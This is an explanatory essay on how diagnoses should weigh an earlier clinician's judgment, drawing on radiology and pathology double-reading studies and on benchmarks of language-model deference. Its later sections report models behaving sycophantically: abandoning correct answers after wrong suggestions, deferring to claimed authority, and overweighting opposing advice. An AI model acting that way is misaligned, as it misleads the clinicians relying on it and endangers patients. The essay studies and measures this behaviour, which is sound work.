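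The test shows that a group of experts adds something, but finding out for which patients is harder. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with identical items. Most groups had only a handful of members, so the researchers merged patients whom simple decision trees could not usefully tell apart, which left seven groups. Physicians' decisions still added information within these seven groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 other patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could have been due to chance.

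### Errors that the clinician and the model share

Suppose a clinician and a model each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. They agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is right in 64/68 of those, or 94%.

Now suppose the model and the clinician are both wrong in 12% of cases. Each is still wrong 20% of the time, so each errs alone in 8%, and both are right in 72%. When they agree, they are right in 72/84 of cases, or 86%. The clinician's agreement multiplies the odds that the model is right by 1.5, instead of by 4 as it would if their errors were independent. When they disagree, each is still right half the time, because they are equally accurate. But they disagree in 16% of cases instead of 32%, so the model gets fewer warnings that it may be wrong.

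To measure how much two parties' errors overlap, a hospital can calculate one party's error rate separately for cases the other got right and cases the other got wrong. In the example, the model is wrong in 10% of the cases the clinician gets right and 60% of the cases the clinician gets wrong. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses such conditional error rates to train systems that assign cases to experts.

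*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that every hospital do such an audit before adopting a language model. The clinician and the model each diagnose the same cases without seeing the other's answer, and reviewers sort the results into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. Keeping the answers separate is essential because the model may otherwise repeat the clinician's. In a trial the paper cites, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first.

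Amoei and colleagues' audit needs many cases. In a hypothetical hospital where clinicians err in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors might be more than 1.2 times that. At those error rates, a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published audit of this kind on a hospital's own cases.

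*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) gives some idea of how often physicians and language models miss the same diagnoses in written cases. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed, and also missed it in the rest.

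Newer models make fewer errors, and the cases they still get wrong may be harder for physicians too. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) compared five AI systems with eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations. In eight cases, all five systems got the main diagnosis wrong, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case also got it wrong. Given the physicians' overall error rate of 43%, we would expect every physician to be wrong in about three of the eight cases at most. But eight cases is a very small sample, and some of the shared errors may reflect a debatable answer key.

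The same data are a reason for caution when the earlier judgment comes from another AI. Doctorina, a medical system whose maker ran the study, missed 27 diagnoses, and the language model Kimi K3 missed 32. Fifteen of the missed diagnoses were the same, compared with about six expected if the two systems' errors were independent.

### Clinicians' decisions in the model's own evidence

Even an order for a blood test can reveal what a physician suspected. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested how well models can predict from such traces. They trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions, using patient demographics, hospital and admission information, and the first day's billing charges. The charges showed, for example, that someone had ordered a test for heart damage, but not the result.

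They compared these models with published ones that used full medical records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't (0.5 is guessing):

| Outcome | Mostly charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
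| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is rough, since the full-record models came from two hospitals and the others from 973. The result shows that a model can predict well with hardly any direct measurements of the patient, but not what share of the accuracy came from clinical suspicion, because charges also reflect routine care and how ill a patient is. A blood test in the middle of the night often means that somebody was worried about the patient, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients with abnormal white-cell counts had better three-year survival, on average, than patients with normal counts taken at unusual hours.

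An assistant may therefore count one suspicion twice, first when it sees the order for a heart test and again when it reads "possible heart attack". The order can also mislead the assistant after the clinician has dropped the suspicion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who rules out a serious condition because a test is normal, while a model still rates the patient as high-risk because the clinician ordered the test.

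### Weighing a judgment or choosing who answers

Learning to defer, a different way to use an expert, trains a system to decide whether to answer each case itself or pass it to someone else. In the standard version, as Montreuil and colleagues describe it, the system picks whoever has the lowest total of expected error and fee for asking. Their own version also chooses what extra information to buy for that expert, since a source that corrects one expert's mistakes may be useless to another.

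Deferring and weighing give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, because the rule of switching when r exceeds p already picks the more reliable party. They differ in the confidence they assign to that answer. If the model is right 80% of the time and the physician 90%, deferring gives the physician's answer a probability of 0.90. Weighing gives it a probability of 0.97 if the model's own answer matches and 0.69 if it doesn't.

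With three possible answers, weighing can select one that neither party chose, which a system that only picks between their two answers cannot do. Suppose the physician in the error table above has written "viral", and the assistant's probabilities are 0.45 for bacteria, 0.40 for no infection and 0.15 for a virus. Multiplying by the table's rates makes "no infection" the most probable answer, at 0.43, because the physician often writes "viral" for patients with no infection and the assistant already ranked that answer a close second.

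Deferral makes more sense when the expert hasn't looked at the case yet, because asking takes time. In a study of bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues tested a rule that deferred to the physician in only one of the seven groups and decided automatically for the other 86% of patients. It admitted 54% of the patients who didn't need to be admitted, compared with the physicians' 77%. But it admitted 97.4% of those who did, below the 99% that guidelines expect.

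Asking is worthwhile only if the answer could change the plan. If a treatment is risky enough to require a 0.83 probability that the patient has the condition, a radiologist's "yes" that raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.70 doesn't change the plan. Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting someone equals the average loss from keeping the model's original plan after hearing the answer. They studied 25 pairs, each made up of one radiologist and one chest condition. With the threshold at 0.83, the radiologist's verdict would not have changed the plan for any X-ray in 18 of the pairs, although the verdicts improved the predictions considerably.

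They also used this value to choose which X-rays a radiologist should review. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, reviewing the 10% of X-rays with the highest value raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. A simple learned deferral rule raised it by 2.9 points, less than the 3.9 from choosing at random. When missing a disease was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, the two methods performed almost equally well, so these results don't show that learning to defer is worse in general. The classifier was also weak, since reviewing half the X-rays raised its accuracy by 33 points.

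These savings don't apply to a verdict that is already in the note, because the hospital has already paid for it. The assistant can use that verdict along with the other information it has.

### Few cases, changing skill and missing outcomes

Most people who record judgments have short track records. If a physician was right in 18 of 20 followed-up cases, the observed reliability is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. An assistant that is 80% confident in a different answer should keep it if the physician's true reliability is 70%, and switch to the physician's answer if it is 97%. To reduce this uncertainty, the estimate can start from the average of similar physicians, much as Kerrigan and colleagues start from a plausible table. If the department's average is 80% and the hospital counts it as 20 extra cases, 16 of them correct, the estimate becomes 34 out of 40,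 or 85%.

Older cases would make the record longer, but they may describe a less experienced physician or a different mix of patients. The model also changes, and a new version may be more accurate on average yet make more of its errors on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift. They want a new audit after every material version change, and admit that this will be hardest where vendors update often.

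Missing outcomes are a more basic obstacle. If a radiologist writes "stable" and nobody takes a biopsy, the hospital may never learn whether the nodule was cancer. The patients who do have biopsies are mostly the ones somebody was worried about, so counting only them would not represent the rest. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers how to judge an adviser when nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to. If decision makers do what seems best on their own information, the observed data cannot show whether following the adviser would have been better. The paper's test works by influencing the decisions, which changes the data.

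Kerrigan and colleagues offer a version of their method that estimates the error table without true answers, using only the labels and the model's probabilities. It still assumes that the labeler and the model make errors independently, and shared errors would make both look more accurate than they are. In the example where clinician and model are both wrong in 12% of cases, they agree in 84%. Someone who knew only the agreement rate, and assumed equal accuracy and independent errors, would estimate that each was right 91% of the time, when the true figure is 80%.

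## What happens when radiologists and pathologists see the first opinion

A second opinion can lose some of its independence if the second reader has seen the first. Radiology and pathology are good places to study this because two specialists often read the same image or slide. The hospital can hide the first opinion from the second reader (a blinded reading) or show it (a non-blinded reading).

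In a 1967 monograph on errors in radiology, Smith used the term "alliterative error" for a mistake that one radiologist makes and a later one repeats. According to Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Smith thought this happened because radiologists read the results of earlier examinations before forming their own opinions, and then tended to agree with them. The original mistake may be a missed abnormality or a harmless finding taken too seriously. The later reader may be the same person, rereading an image they misjudged the first time.

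Medical records contain many repeated mistakes. Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, reviewed delayed diagnoses in radiology and found that the error often persisted across several examinations. A case report, *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, describes three successive chest X-rays on which radiologists apparently dismissed the same clearly visible round structure. The report attributes the second and third errors to the influence of the earlier readings. But the structure might have misled all three radiologists for the same reason, even if none had read the others' reports.

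Error rates can be just as ambiguous. Nanapragasam and colleagues studied reports that trainees drafted and consultants then checked, according to Radiology Business. These made up 18% of all reporting but 52% of the erroneous reports, which implies an error rate about five times that of other reports. The researchers think the drafts biased the consultants. However, trainee reports from outside normal working hours appeared among the errors about twice as often as expected, so urgent cases or tired staff may explain part of the difference.

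### A randomized trial with skin biopsies

Randomly choosing which cases come with a first opinion lets researchers separate that opinion's influence from the difficulty both readers face. Joann Elmore and colleagues did this in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022). They recruited 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease under the microscope, to read biopsies of pigment-cell growths. The 90 cases fell into five classes, from harmless moles (class I) to the more advanced invasive melanomas (class V).

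In HPN's *Potential dangers of first diagnoses* (2022), each participant read 18 cases with no other opinion available. At least a year later, they read the same slides again without being told that they were repeats. For a random subset of cases, they saw a real diagnosis by another experienced dermatopathologist, which was always either more or less severe than their own earlier one. For the remaining cases, the researchers said that no earlier diagnosis was available. These cases served as the control, because some participants would have changed their minds on a second look anyway. The two rounds produced 5,322 readings.

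Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own as participants who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs (1.19 to 1.59). Elmore suggests in MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* that the more severe diagnoses had a stronger effect because doctors worry about missing something.

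Few participants seem to have known how much an earlier diagnosis affected them. In a survey before the trial, most said they preferred to see it, but none said it influenced them greatly, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022). MDedge reports that 31% said it did not influence them at all. In the trial, that group was 1.29 times as likely to raise a diagnosis after seeing a more severe one, compared with 1.64 times for the others. This difference could be due to chance, and the two groups were almost equally likely to lower a diagnosis after seeing a less severe one.

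Elmore says the most alarming result was that participants abandoned correct diagnoses. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made participants 1.96 times as likely to raise their original diagnosis when it was correct, and 1.46 times as likely when it was incorrect. This doesn't mean that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. The confidence intervals overlap, and a relative risk multiplies the rate in the control cases, which is probably lower for correct diagnoses. If the control rates were 10% for correct diagnoses and 30% for incorrect ones, for example, the rates after seeing the other opinion would be about 20% and 44%, a larger rise for the incorrect diagnoses.

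The trial can't show whether seeing a first opinion makes dermatopathologists less accurate overall. The opinion always differed from the participant's earlier reading, so anyone who had been right the first time was shown a wrong opinion. In ordinary practice, many first opinions would confirm a correct diagnosis or correct a mistake.

A change of mind also doesn't prove over-deference, because a justified switch can still turn out to be wrong. Suppose a dermatopathologist gives a probability of 0.55 to class II (moderately abnormal cells) and 0.45 to class III (severely abnormal cells, or melanoma that has not yet invaded). A colleague, who writes "class III" for 60% of true class III biopsies and 25% of class II ones, has written it for this biopsy. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, so the probability of class III rises to 0.66 and the dermatopathologist should switch. In about a third of such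 cases the lesion will be class II, and the trial would count the switch as a move away from the correct diagnosis.

Strictly defined, anchoring differs from this kind of updating. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* explains that an anchor pulls people's estimates towards it even when it is a random number. Elmore's participants saw the honest opinions of qualified colleagues, so their shifts could include both anchoring and reasonable updating. Researchers could isolate the anchoring by showing participants randomly drawn diagnoses and telling them that the diagnoses are random.

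### Three readers with the same accuracy but more agreement

*Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of single readings of 100 skin biopsies with that of the combined diagnoses of three dermatopathologists. All three worked alone in the blinded sets, while in the non-blinded sets the second saw the first diagnosis and the third saw both earlier ones. The combined diagnosis was the majority's choice, or the middle of their three classes if all three differed, and it counted as correct if it matched the consensus of an expert panel.

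| | Single reader | Three blinded readers | Three readers, non-blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis correct | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three agree | | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agree when the combined diagnosis is wrong | | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three differ | | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Extra readers helped about as much whether or not they saw the earlier opinions. This was also true for the 45 cases on which many dermatopathologists had wanted a second opinion, and when diagnoses were grouped into three classes instead of five. The later readers must have contributed some judgment of their own, because the combined diagnosis would have been no better than a single reader's if they had merely copied.

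The comparison is less clean than Elmore's because Kerr and colleagues took the blinded readings from an earlier study, and the later readers in the non-blinded sets were different people with slightly more experience. The confidence interval for blinded accuracy also runs from 66.3% to 72.1%, so the study could have missed a real difference of two points in either direction.

Seeing earlier opinions had a clearer effect on agreement, and it made a unanimous diagnosis weaker evidence of a correct one. The figures in the table imply that three blinded readers who agree are right about 88% of the time, compared with 85% for non-blinded readers. Unanimity multiplies the odds that the combined diagnosis is correct by about 3.4 in blinded sets, but only 2.4 in non-blinded ones. Disagreement also became less useful as a warning of error. At least one reader dissented in 81% of the blinded sets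 that reached a wrong diagnosis, but in only 70% of the non-blinded ones.

One biopsy in the study shows how serious an error can be when readers agree on it. The expert panel put the biopsy in class V, the most dangerous. Seven of the 16 sets of non-blinded readers who diagnosed it reached a combined diagnosis of class III or lower, which would mean no invasive melanoma. In two of those seven sets, all three readers chose class III, so a doctor who received either result would have had little reason to ask for a fourth opinion.

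Third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers, rating their confidence 0.56 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6 than when any of the three disagreed. That gap is sizeable because nine out of ten ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Kerr and colleagues warn that unanimity could produce confidence in a wrong diagnosis. It may well do so, but part of the gap probably arises because easy cases make readers both agree and feel sure. Comparing these readers with equally unanimous blinded readers would help separate the two explanations.

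Some of the diagnoses counted as wrong may also be defensible. The reference diagnoses came from three experts, not from following patients for years to see whose lesions spread. In earlier work, dermatopathologists agreed with each other less than half the time on lesions in the three middle classes.

### Breast screening in England and the Netherlands

In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides, which is called arbitration. Cooper and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women from 43 screening centres. For 34% of the women, the computer system hid the first reader's decision from the second.

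When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time in non-blinded reading and 69.8% in blinded reading. Second readers would produce a gap this large if they copied about one in six of the first readers' recalls and judged the rest independently. But when the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time under either method.

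This one-sided influence matters because most centres sent only disagreements to arbitration, so a second reader who copied a mistaken recall prevented the third reading that might have corrected it. Consistent with this, 20.6% of women recalled after non-blinded reading had cancer, compared with 22.1% after blinded reading. Screening detected cancer in 0.86% of women with non-blinded reading and 0.88% with blinded reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

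Blinding may not fully explain the fewer false alarms. First readers decide before there is another opinion to see, yet they too recalled fewer women when the second reading was blinded (5.09%, compared with 5.35%). That gap is more than half the size of the one for second readers (4.73%, compared with 5.18%). Centres that use blinding may have more experienced staff or serve different women, or first readers may act differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision. Blinding was also associated with fewer recalls within the six centres that used both methods, which suggests that differences between centres don't explain the whole effect. But the readers there chose whether to use blinding, and the careful ones may have chosen it more often.

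Cooper and colleagues compare their results with those of a Dutch programme that had no arbitration and recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. There, blinding increased recalls. Sensitivity in the table is the share of all cancers that screening caught, counting those that appeared in the two years (Netherlands) or three years (England) afterwards:

| | England, blinded | England, non-blinded | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, non-blinded |
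|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.96% | 4.16% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 83% | 83% | 76% |

Under the Dutch rule, a second reader can change the outcome only by recalling a woman whom the first reader has cleared. The lower sensitivity of non-blinded reading therefore suggests that seeing a verdict of "normal" discouraged second readers from recalling some women who had cancer. English second readers did not show this reluctance, perhaps because they knew that arbitration would follow. The Dutch programme switched between the two methods every month, so differences between centres are less likely to explain its result than the English one. However, the number of cancers found at screening did not clearly differ between the methods, so the seven-point gap in sensitivity may overstate the effect.

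A later Dutch study, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), followed 99,013 screens in which the second reader did not see the first reader's opinion. The second readers recalled 612 women whom the first reader had cleared, and 82 of them had cancer. Deferring to the first reader would have spared the other 530 women extra tests but missed the 82 cancers. It is hard to judge whether finding those cancers justified the extra tests, because the additional invasive cancers were more often low grade, and some might never have caused harm.

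### Following the more experienced reader

People don't give every first opinion the same weight. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from one Scottish service, where second readers could choose to see the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more years of experience than they did, and less often with those who had fewer.

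Agreement rose with the first reader's experience and fell with the second's, which is what we would expect if junior readers deferred to senior ones. If experienced readers were just more accurate and therefore easier to agree with, agreement should have risen with the experience of either reader. The evidence is indirect, because the records didn't show who had looked at the first opinion, and the study had only 11 readers.

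De Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's level of agreement and the rates of recall or cancer detection. They caution that this doesn't rule out harm, since they had no data on cancers that appeared between screenings. If more experienced readers are more accurate, leaning on a senior colleague is roughly consistent with the calculation of weights. But junior readers may also lean on whoever seems authoritative. De Vries and colleagues cite a study in which wrong suggestions from an AI system influenced mammogram readers at every level of experience, especially the least experienced.

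### How readers can move without becoming less accurate

Suppose two equally accurate pathologists disagree about 100 slides, and on each slide one of them is right. Each pathologist is then right on about 50 slides. If the second pathologist sees the first one's diagnoses and switches to them on 20 slides chosen at random, about 10 switches will correct a mistake and 10 will introduce one. The second pathologist is about as accurate as before, but the two now agree on 20 more slides, and they are both wrong on about half of those.

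This could explain why Kerr and colleagues found no loss of accuracy even though their readers agreed more. Accuracy improves if the second reader switches to the first reader's opinion mainly when it is right, and falls if the second reader switches too often to match a confident but careless first reader. The effect also depends on how the hospital handles disagreements. In England, a copied recall skips arbitration and can lead to a needless test, while in the Netherlands a copied "normal" can leave a cancer undetected.

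Kerr and colleagues suggest that the second reader work without seeing the first opinion, then discuss any disagreement with the first reader. *Let us talk about mistakes*, a review of errors in radiology, also advises radiologists to interpret an image before reading anyone else's report. This advice doesn't extend to earlier images. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, describe a 49-year-old woman with a possible distortion in one breast that looked stable when radiologists compared it with scans from the previous three years. Scans going back eight years showed it had slowly become more conspicuous, and a biopsy found cancer. Chotai and colleagues recommend both taking a fresh look before reading old reports and comparing the new scan with several old ones.

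### Which results may apply to AI models

The reasoning about agreement doesn't depend on human psychology, so a model's agreement with a pathologist's verdict usually adds less if the model read the verdict first. How much less depends on how often that model follows a wrong verdict. The human figures, such as one copied recall in six, don't measure the effect in a model.

Elmore's trial also gives a reason to test a model's independence instead of asking the model about it. Dermatopathologists who said earlier diagnoses did not influence them still moved towards those diagnoses, and a model's claim that its conclusion was independent could be just as mistaken. A test would need something like Elmore's control cases, since a model may also change its answer just because someone asks again.

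Other parts of the human results depend on the workplace. A junior radiologist may go along with a senior colleague to avoid an argument, and a second reader in England knows that someone else will settle a disagreement. An AI model has no colleague to offend, although it may have learned similar habits from human-written text. It also need not share the readers' tendency to value experience over other signs of reliability, or to make a diagnosis more severe more readily than less severe.

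The second readers in these studies also had the slide or the mammogram. An assistant that receives only a written report has to rely on what the first reader chose to describe. It cannot notice a shadow that the radiologist overlooked, so its agreement would add little even if someone had deleted the diagnosis from the report first.

Hiding the first opinion can also harm such an assistant's judgment more than a human reader's. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told MDedge that a first report sometimes contains critical information that a second reader needs. A human reader without the report still has the slide, but an assistant that has never seen a nodule's earlier scan has only the word "stable" as evidence that the nodule hasn't changed.

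## How to measure the weight a model gives

In the basic experiment, a tester gives a model the same case three times. For the emergency note, the tester would submit it once without the last line, once with "likely viral" and once with "likely bacterial", and ask for a diagnosis each time. The findings stay the same, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the last line. The tester needs an old case with an established diagnosis to know which line is correct.

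Each version needs many runs, because language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same note differently each time. Suppose a model says "bacterial" in 8 of 10 runs without the physician's line and in 6 of 10 with it. That gap could easily be luck, but luck would be a very unlikely explanation if the percentages were the same over 500 runs of each version. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues ran two of their three models 500 times on each version of a question.

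The wording around the judgment also has to match. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, gave models the same suggestion in three phrasings. When the suggestion was correct, Gemma3-4B, a small model, made the same choice to keep or change its answer under all three phrasings on only 7.8% of questions. Randomness can't explain this, because the model's answers before the suggestion agreed across three runs on 99% of questions. Earlier work cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that models appear more or less sycophantic depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion.

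Poorly matched comparisons can exaggerate an effect. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, told models that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5-mini was about 14 percentage points less accurate after the clinicians' version than after the neighbours' version. When the researchers kept the conversation and wording fixed and changed only the description of the source, the gap was 6.9 points.

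### The weight-of-advice formula

Psychologists have a standard measure for people who make an estimate, hear advice and then estimate again. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, credit it to Harvey and Fischer, who introduced it in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, hears 60% from an AI system and settles on 46%, they have moved 6 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In research cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people move about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, though general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system moved 54%. Rosbach and colleagues describe 50% as generally rational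 for well-meant, independent advice, but that also assumes the adviser is about as accurate as the person.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the formula works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. A pathologist who moves from 58% to 55% after hearing 60% gets a weight of −1.5, though the change may only reflect a second look at the image. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, even though independent agreement should make the pathologist more confident.

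Weight of advice is also hard to calculate for diagnoses, because there is no numerical distance between "viral" and "bacterial". A tester could use probabilities instead and count "viral" as a probability of 0 for bacterial infection. But the assistant that correctly lowered its probability of bacterial infection from 0.80 to 0.63 after reading "likely viral" would then have a weight of advice of 0.21, and one that correctly went from 0.99 to 0.98 would have about 0.01, as though it had ignored the physician.

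A better measure for diagnoses divides the actual change in log-odds by the change that Bayes' rule requires. Both of these assistants should change their log-odds by 0.85 and do, so both score 1. A score above 1 indicates over-deference, and one below 1 under-deference. But the tester has to know how reliable the physician is and how much the physician's evidence overlaps with the model's.

### Correction rate and retention rate

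If a model gives only an answer, the tester can count how often the answer changes. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects after receiving correct advice. The retention rate is the share of initially right answers that it keeps after receiving wrong advice.

Suppose three models each answer 200 questions and get 100 right. The tester then contradicts every answer, giving correct advice after the wrong answers and wrong advice after the right ones:

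| Invented model | Correction rate | Retention rate | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 90% | 100 of 200 |
| Compliant | 90% | 10% | 100 of 200 |
| Selective | 70% | 70% | 140 of 200 |

The stubborn and compliant models have the same overall accuracy, although the stubborn one rejects nearly all the good advice and the compliant one accepts nearly all the bad. Fang and colleagues separately record how often a model withdraws its diagnosis without giving another. Withdrawing a correct diagnosis has different consequences from replacing it with a wrong one, even if both count as errors.

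Some tests measure only retention. In PARROT, a benchmark by Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, models answer a neutral version of each question and a version in which an authority asserts a false answer. On such a test, the stubborn model in the table would score 90%, the selective one would score 70%, and a model that ignored every earlier judgment would score 100%.

A test in which the earlier judgment is always wrong also can't distinguish warranted from excessive weight. A model that rightly defers to a more reliable source will still be wrong whenever the source is, and this test includes only those cases. The model's justified switches to the source's answer therefore look the same as those of a model that would follow anybody.

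Counting every change of answer as sycophancy causes a different distortion. *SycEval*, by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, reported sycophancy in 58% of cases, but that figure includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, which were the majority according to the preprint *PARROT* (2025). *FIGS* (2026) re-examined 40 answers flagged by SycEval's method and found that 9 were valid corrections.

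The content of the correct advice also matters. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures whether a model abandons right answers under pushback that adds no new information, and whether it corrects wrong answers after receiving relevant evidence. A model could do well on both tests and still ignore a reliable physician who wrote down a conclusion without the evidence for it.

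### Correction selectivity in SycoBench-600

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) uses 600 multiple-choice questions to test how models respond to both correct and wrong suggestions. It measures correction selectivity as the correction rate minus the share of right answers that a model abandons after a wrong suggestion. The stubborn and compliant models above would both score 0, and the selective one would score 40 percentage points.

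Nee and colleagues reanalysed Sinha's results for seven models, leaving out 45 questions whose answer options had needed repair, and ran three small models themselves. The last column below follows from their figures and shows how often a model would be right after the tester had contradicted all its answers:

| Model | Correction rate | Retention rate | Selectivity (points) | Right after suggestion |
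|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 91.7% | 71.6 | 89.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 52.4% | 52.2 | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 96.1% | 27.7 | 82.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 31.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.8% | 50.1% | −14.1 | 45.1% |

These models are old or small, but their results show how much the two rates can differ. SmolLM3-3B corrected every mistake only because it adopted every suggestion. Gemma3-4B was more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion than to accept a correct suggestion.

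Claude 3.5 Haiku has higher selectivity than GPT-4o-mini but would end up with far fewer right answers. This is because selectivity weights both rates equally, while most suggestions in the benchmark are wrong, since the models' first answers are mostly right. If half of the suggestions were correct, Haiku would get 76% of answers right and GPT-4o-mini 64%. A hospital choosing between the two models would need to know how often its clinicians are right when they disagree with each one.

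Zero selectivity can be the right result. If a source is right 95% of the time and a model is never more than 80% sure, the model should always follow the source, which gives it a correction rate of 100% and a retention rate of 0%.

Accurate models are also harder to measure because they give few wrong answers to correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash's first answer was wrong in only 78 of 1,665 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for its selectivity of 54 points runs from 40 to 69.

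### The stick-or-switch test

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical exam questions and published clinical cases. A model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn offers another wrong answer, and the model can keep its choice or switch. In another version, the correct answer is missing, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep it.

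Most models did worse this way than when they saw all the options at once. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, 14 of the 17 models lost accuracy. The average loss was 16.4 percentage points when models had to defend a correct answer and 32.4 when they had to defend "none of the above". Small risks add up over a conversation. A model with a 5% chance of switching wrongly at each of three turns has an 86% chance of keeping its answer throughout.

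Since every new suggestion in these two versions is wrong, a model would do best by never switching from its first choice. Guo, Yan and colleagues therefore added a version in which the correct answer appears after the model has chosen "none of the above". Models often switched to it at nearly the same rate as to a wrong answer, in some cases about 50%.

### Comparing a model with an ideal observer

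Correction and retention rates don't show how far a model's confidence should have moved. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing models with an ideal Bayesian observer, an imaginary reasoner that starts with the model's own confidence and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

Researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two options, calibrated against its accuracy. In a second prompt, they told the model that another language model had answered the same question. They included that other model's accuracy, from 50% to 100%, and its answer, which agreed with the first choice, opposed it or was blanked out. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could combine any answer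 with any accuracy.

They also either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx". A language model has no memory of its first answer unless the answer is in the prompt. People can't choose to forget an answer, so Rosbach and colleagues waited two weeks before showing their pathologists the same images with AI advice.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer after opposing advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Even without advice, showing the model its answer raised its confidence about 21 percentage points too high. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) similarly found that presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence.

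When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it would have moved the ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. For example, if a model is 80% confident and a source with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37% and reverse its answer. If the same source agreed, the model's confidence should rise to 90%, and a rise 1.095 times as large would take it to 91%.

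After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence was on average about 9 points too high when its first answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. A test with only visible answers might have suggested that the model gave opposing advice slightly too little weight. After subtracting the confidence boost from seeing its own answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.

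An ideal observer switches answers when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so an adviser with 50% accuracy should have no effect. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not when its confidence was below 0.77 if the adviser was 50% accurate, below 0.92 if the adviser was 60% accurate, and below 0.96 if the adviser was 70% accurate.

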